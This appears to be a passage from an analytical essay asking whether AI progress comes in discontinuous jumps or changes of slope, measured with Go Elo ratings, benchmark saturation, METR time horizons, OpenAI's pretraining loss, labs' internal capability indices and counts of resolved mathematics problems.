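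Christiano answered that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, so the trend line was not drawn with hindsight. (The graph appeared in Grace's report of December 2013.) He also said that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points, the number that separates two amateur ranks, so his estimate of about ten years already uses the metric Yudkowsky wanted.

Yudkowsky's concern does apply to anyone who measures strength in actual handicaps. In DeepMind's 2016 tournament, some programs received four handicap stones, which under its rules were equivalent to three free moves. These raised Pachi's rating by 458 points, Zen's by 525 and Crazy Stone's by 597. A free move was worth about 153 points to the weakest of the three programs and 199 to the strongest. If this pattern continues at higher levels, a given Elo gain there corresponds to fewer stones, and AlphaGo looks less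 exceptional when measured in stones.

Different rating scales can give very different gaps between the same players. The site computer-go.info counts each professional rank as a third of a stone and equates a 1-dan professional with an amateur of 6⅓ dan. On that scale, Fan Hui would be less than one stone stronger than a 6-dan program like Crazy Stone. DeepMind's ratings put him at 2908, which is 979 points, or more than four amateur ranks, above Crazy Stone.

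### What people predicted

The same disagreement about ranks may explain why forecasts based on similar trends differed so much. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in 2015, one year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they improved by about one dan a year.

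Assuming progress of one rank a year can give both answers, depending on how professional ranks are counted. On computer-go.info's scale, the best professionals are equivalent to 9 amateur dan, four stones above Zen's 5 dan in 2011, so a program would reach their level in 2015. If each professional rank counts as a full year instead, a 6-dan amateur program would need ten more years. Yamashita's success is therefore some evidence that AlphaGo's first victories came close to when the trend predicted. But Brundage pointed out that progress slowed after 2011, so the same extrapolation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date. Michael Bowling, a researcher on game-playing AI, told him around that time that superhuman Go was at most five years away.

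Yudkowsky remembered skilled forecasters giving AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol. A commenter checked the records of two forecasting sites and found forecasts of 65% on Good Judgment Open and 64% on Metaculus just before the match began on 9 March 2016. Both forecasts had been fairly stable since early February, when forecasters already knew that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui 5–0.

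## Jumps and changes of pace in language-model benchmarks

Elo ratings can rise for decades, as they did on the chess list, but most benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are sets of questions scored by the percentage a model answers correctly. That percentage changes slowly near 0% and 100% and quickly in between, so steady improvement can look like a sudden jump.

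FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

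Suppose the odds of solving a problem had grown by the same factor every month, which is what steady progress means on the Elo scale. To go from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, the odds would have to multiply by about 5.3 every three and a half months. The score would then follow this path:

| Months since launch | −7 | −3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 7 | 10.5 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 22% | 59% | 89% | 98% |

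Seven months of progress adds about 5 percentage points before the launch and 54 after it. Anyone who extended a straight line through the early scores would see a huge jump, although the underlying rate of improvement never changed. The path is only an illustration, since it treats all the problems as equally hard. Progress may have sped up, but two scores near opposite ends of the scale aren't enough to tell.

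### Emergent abilities

Researchers argued over a version of this problem several years earlier. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In arithmetic, for instance, scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

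Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring often created the leap. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns credit only if all five are right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. With credit for each digit, the same improvement looks steady. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

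That explanation did not cover every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The pattern remained when they switched to continuous scoring. So a sudden rise on one task can be real even when the model's general improvement is smooth.

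### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One way around the ceiling is to combine many benchmarks of different difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats a benchmark roughly as Elo treats an opponent. Epoch estimates an ability θ for each model, and a difficulty b and a steepness a for each benchmark, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

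Epoch's index links old benchmarks to new ones through models tested on both, so it can keep rising after an old benchmark saturates. Its zero point and units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change of slope in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (explained below), a mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning coding tasks. A curve with more adjustable parameters can always match past data at least as well as a simpler one, so the researchers judged curves by how well they predicted later data. They fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the data up to a given date and measured each curve's prediction error over the following six months. They then added one more observation and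 repeated the test.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the new rate precisely.

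WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that laboratories have not trained for. But it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and laboratories have concentrated their training. Epoch therefore warns that the acceleration may not extend to other work.

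Lewis (2026) argues more fundamentally, in *General capability*, that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size like the degrees on a thermometer, so benchmark results can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. This matters less for jumps than for changes of slope. If we know how the old curve would have continued, a lead in months stays the same under any change of scale that keeps the models in the same order, such as converting Elo to odds. A change of slope depends on the scale, because stretching the top makes steady progress appear to speed up, and squeezing it can make an acceleration disappear.

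### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses units with a plainer meaning. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

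METR estimated in 2025 that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR updated its tasks for 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the newer pace at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. It had not slowed by November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, again about tenfold a year.

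A lead over the trend is easy to express in months:

months ahead of trend = doubling time × log₂(actual horizon ÷ predicted horizon)

Suppose the trend predicts ten hours and a new model reaches 20. The model is one doubling ahead, which is 3.6 months of progress on the current trend and seven months on the slower 2025 trend. The same result therefore looks almost twice as surprising when compared with the 2025 trend.

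AI Impacts' threshold of ten years is of little use here because METR could not measure a jump that large. A ten-year lead would take about 17 doublings on the seven-month trend and 33 on the 3.6-month trend. Starting from 27 hours, the longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported for a public model, 17 doublings lead to tasks of roughly 2,000 working years and 33 to tasks of well over 100 million. With the tasks it was using in May 2026, METR already considered results above 16 hours unreliable.

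A jump in level gives a lead that stays the same size. After a change of slope the lead keeps growing:

lead = initial jump + (new rate ÷ old rate − 1) × time since the change

Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 nearly doubles the growth rate, so each year on the new trend adds about 11 months to the lead over the old one. Even without a sudden jump, a model would be ten years ahead of the old trend after almost 11 years.

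The models' lead over the seven-month doubling trend seems to have grown. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* put o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, all released in 2025, one to three months ahead of the trend. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so the trend would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. METR found 27 hours, which is 1.9 doublings higher, or 13 months ahead. The comparison is rough because METR had added harder tasks in the meantime.

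ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would shift all the models' horizons together and leave the slope of the trend unchanged. But the slope could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

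The choice of tasks may matter more. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. The period is short, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a growth rate measured on tidy tasks also holds for messy ones.

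### Pretraining loss

The sharpest change of slope in 2026 was in pretraining loss, which is measured without giving the model any tasks. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the text that actually follows. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

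Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. OpenAI's models therefore ended that period about 4.6 years ahead of the earlier trend. If the new rate lasts, they will be ten years ahead by late 2027.

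But the lead is large partly because the earlier trend was so flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. On this account, a model finished around March 2026 put two years of delayed research into use at once, and larger training runs followed. AI Impacts' measure does not count catching up after a stall toward the lead if the trend starts before the stall, but here nearly the whole baseline falls within the stall. gw does not claim to have proved this explanation, though it fits the timing and does not require a new source of faster progress.

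Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces, which can shift the loss, and the test data were limited. Mowshowitz doubts this explains the pattern, and a change made in 2024 would not by itself produce a bend in 2026.

Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a falling loss curve for Anthropic's models but notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI's progress on benchmarks therefore sped up while its loss was almost flat.

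In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers noted a break in the trend of OpenAI's loss, but not in the ECI or METR's own index. They hypothesized that models differ in how well they use several pieces of output, which a test of single predictions would not measure.

### The laboratories' own trend tests

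Google DeepMind found no comparable break in its own results. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Hardware and effort also complicate the question of whether AlphaGo was a sudden jump, but here Google DeepMind adjusted for them itself, using data that outsiders cannot see.

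By contrast, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, called AECI, shows a speed-up. Anthropic gave METR access to the index along with much other data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities have advanced since October 2025 at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. At that pace, each year puts capabilities between about four months and two years further ahead of the earlier trend. Mowshowitz also cites somewhat lower earlier figures from Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents it publishes with its models: at least 1.5 times from the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from one for a Haiku model.

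Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

The public data alone could also fit a jump. Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's released models could be described as a single step up at Claude Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress, but says the unreleased models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep. Because there are so few models after the break, a larger jump with a smaller increase in slope can also fit the data.

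A separate argument concerns the cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist separated the ECI by laboratory and found one break each for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The industry's best results did not speed up twice, because the lead passed from OpenAI to Anthropic. Anthropic's break may therefore reflect the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made earlier.

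These separate dates are also evidence against Lewis's objection. If the ECI merely exaggerated progress above a certain score, both companies' trends should have steepened at that score. But Anthropic's models passed the score at which OpenAI's trend had steepened and kept improving at their earlier rate until late 2025.

The cause of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a trend test. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy defines "dramatic acceleration" by two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and automation of that research must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR concluded that AI automation probably accounts for most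 of the continuing speed-up, but its reasons are redacted. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic meets the condition on speed, but the case for automation as a plausible cause is much weaker.

### Counting solved mathematics problems

Some of the largest recent changes appear in counts of discoveries. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record was four in a year. djbinder suggests that mathematicians' shock may be most similar to what professional Go players went through after AlphaGo.

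The size of the jump depends on the baseline. At the record pace of four a year, 32 resolutions would take eight years, which puts the six-month burst 7.5 years ahead. But that pace was exceptional, and the 32 exceed the total for 1992 to 2025. Against the average for those 34 years, the burst is more than 33 years ahead, enough for AI Impacts' moderate class. In the older *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal found that well-known conjectures had a half-life of about 117 years, meaning that half remained unsolved after that long. At that rate, resolving 32% of a list would take 65 years, which makes the jump larger still. Bergal warns that the sample contains only remembered conjectures, and people may remember the solved ones better.

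A jump in the count of solved problems need not mean an equal jump in ability. Each problem is either solved or not, so a system can improve for years without adding to the count and then solve many problems once it reaches their level of difficulty. The count also depends on how many problems anyone tries. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the results that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, more than any group of mathematicians could have attempted in the same time, and obtained 372 results, each taking about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average.

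Someone must also decide what counts as solved, and when. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. The recorded dates of solutions can also mislead. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website tracking problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but people had solved some of these years earlier without the site's operators knowing.

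A fixed list of problems makes it possible to calculate the share solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives this as one reason for keeping a curated set of open problems. djbinder's list has the same advantage, but frequent mentions show how much attention a problem gets rather than how hard it is. The list also counts the Riemann hypothesis, resolved in November 2026, the same as any other entry. The AI results do not seem to come mainly from finding counterexamples, which might be easier. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

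The list also has a ceiling. Only 68 of the 100 problems remain, and at the recent pace they would last about 13 months.
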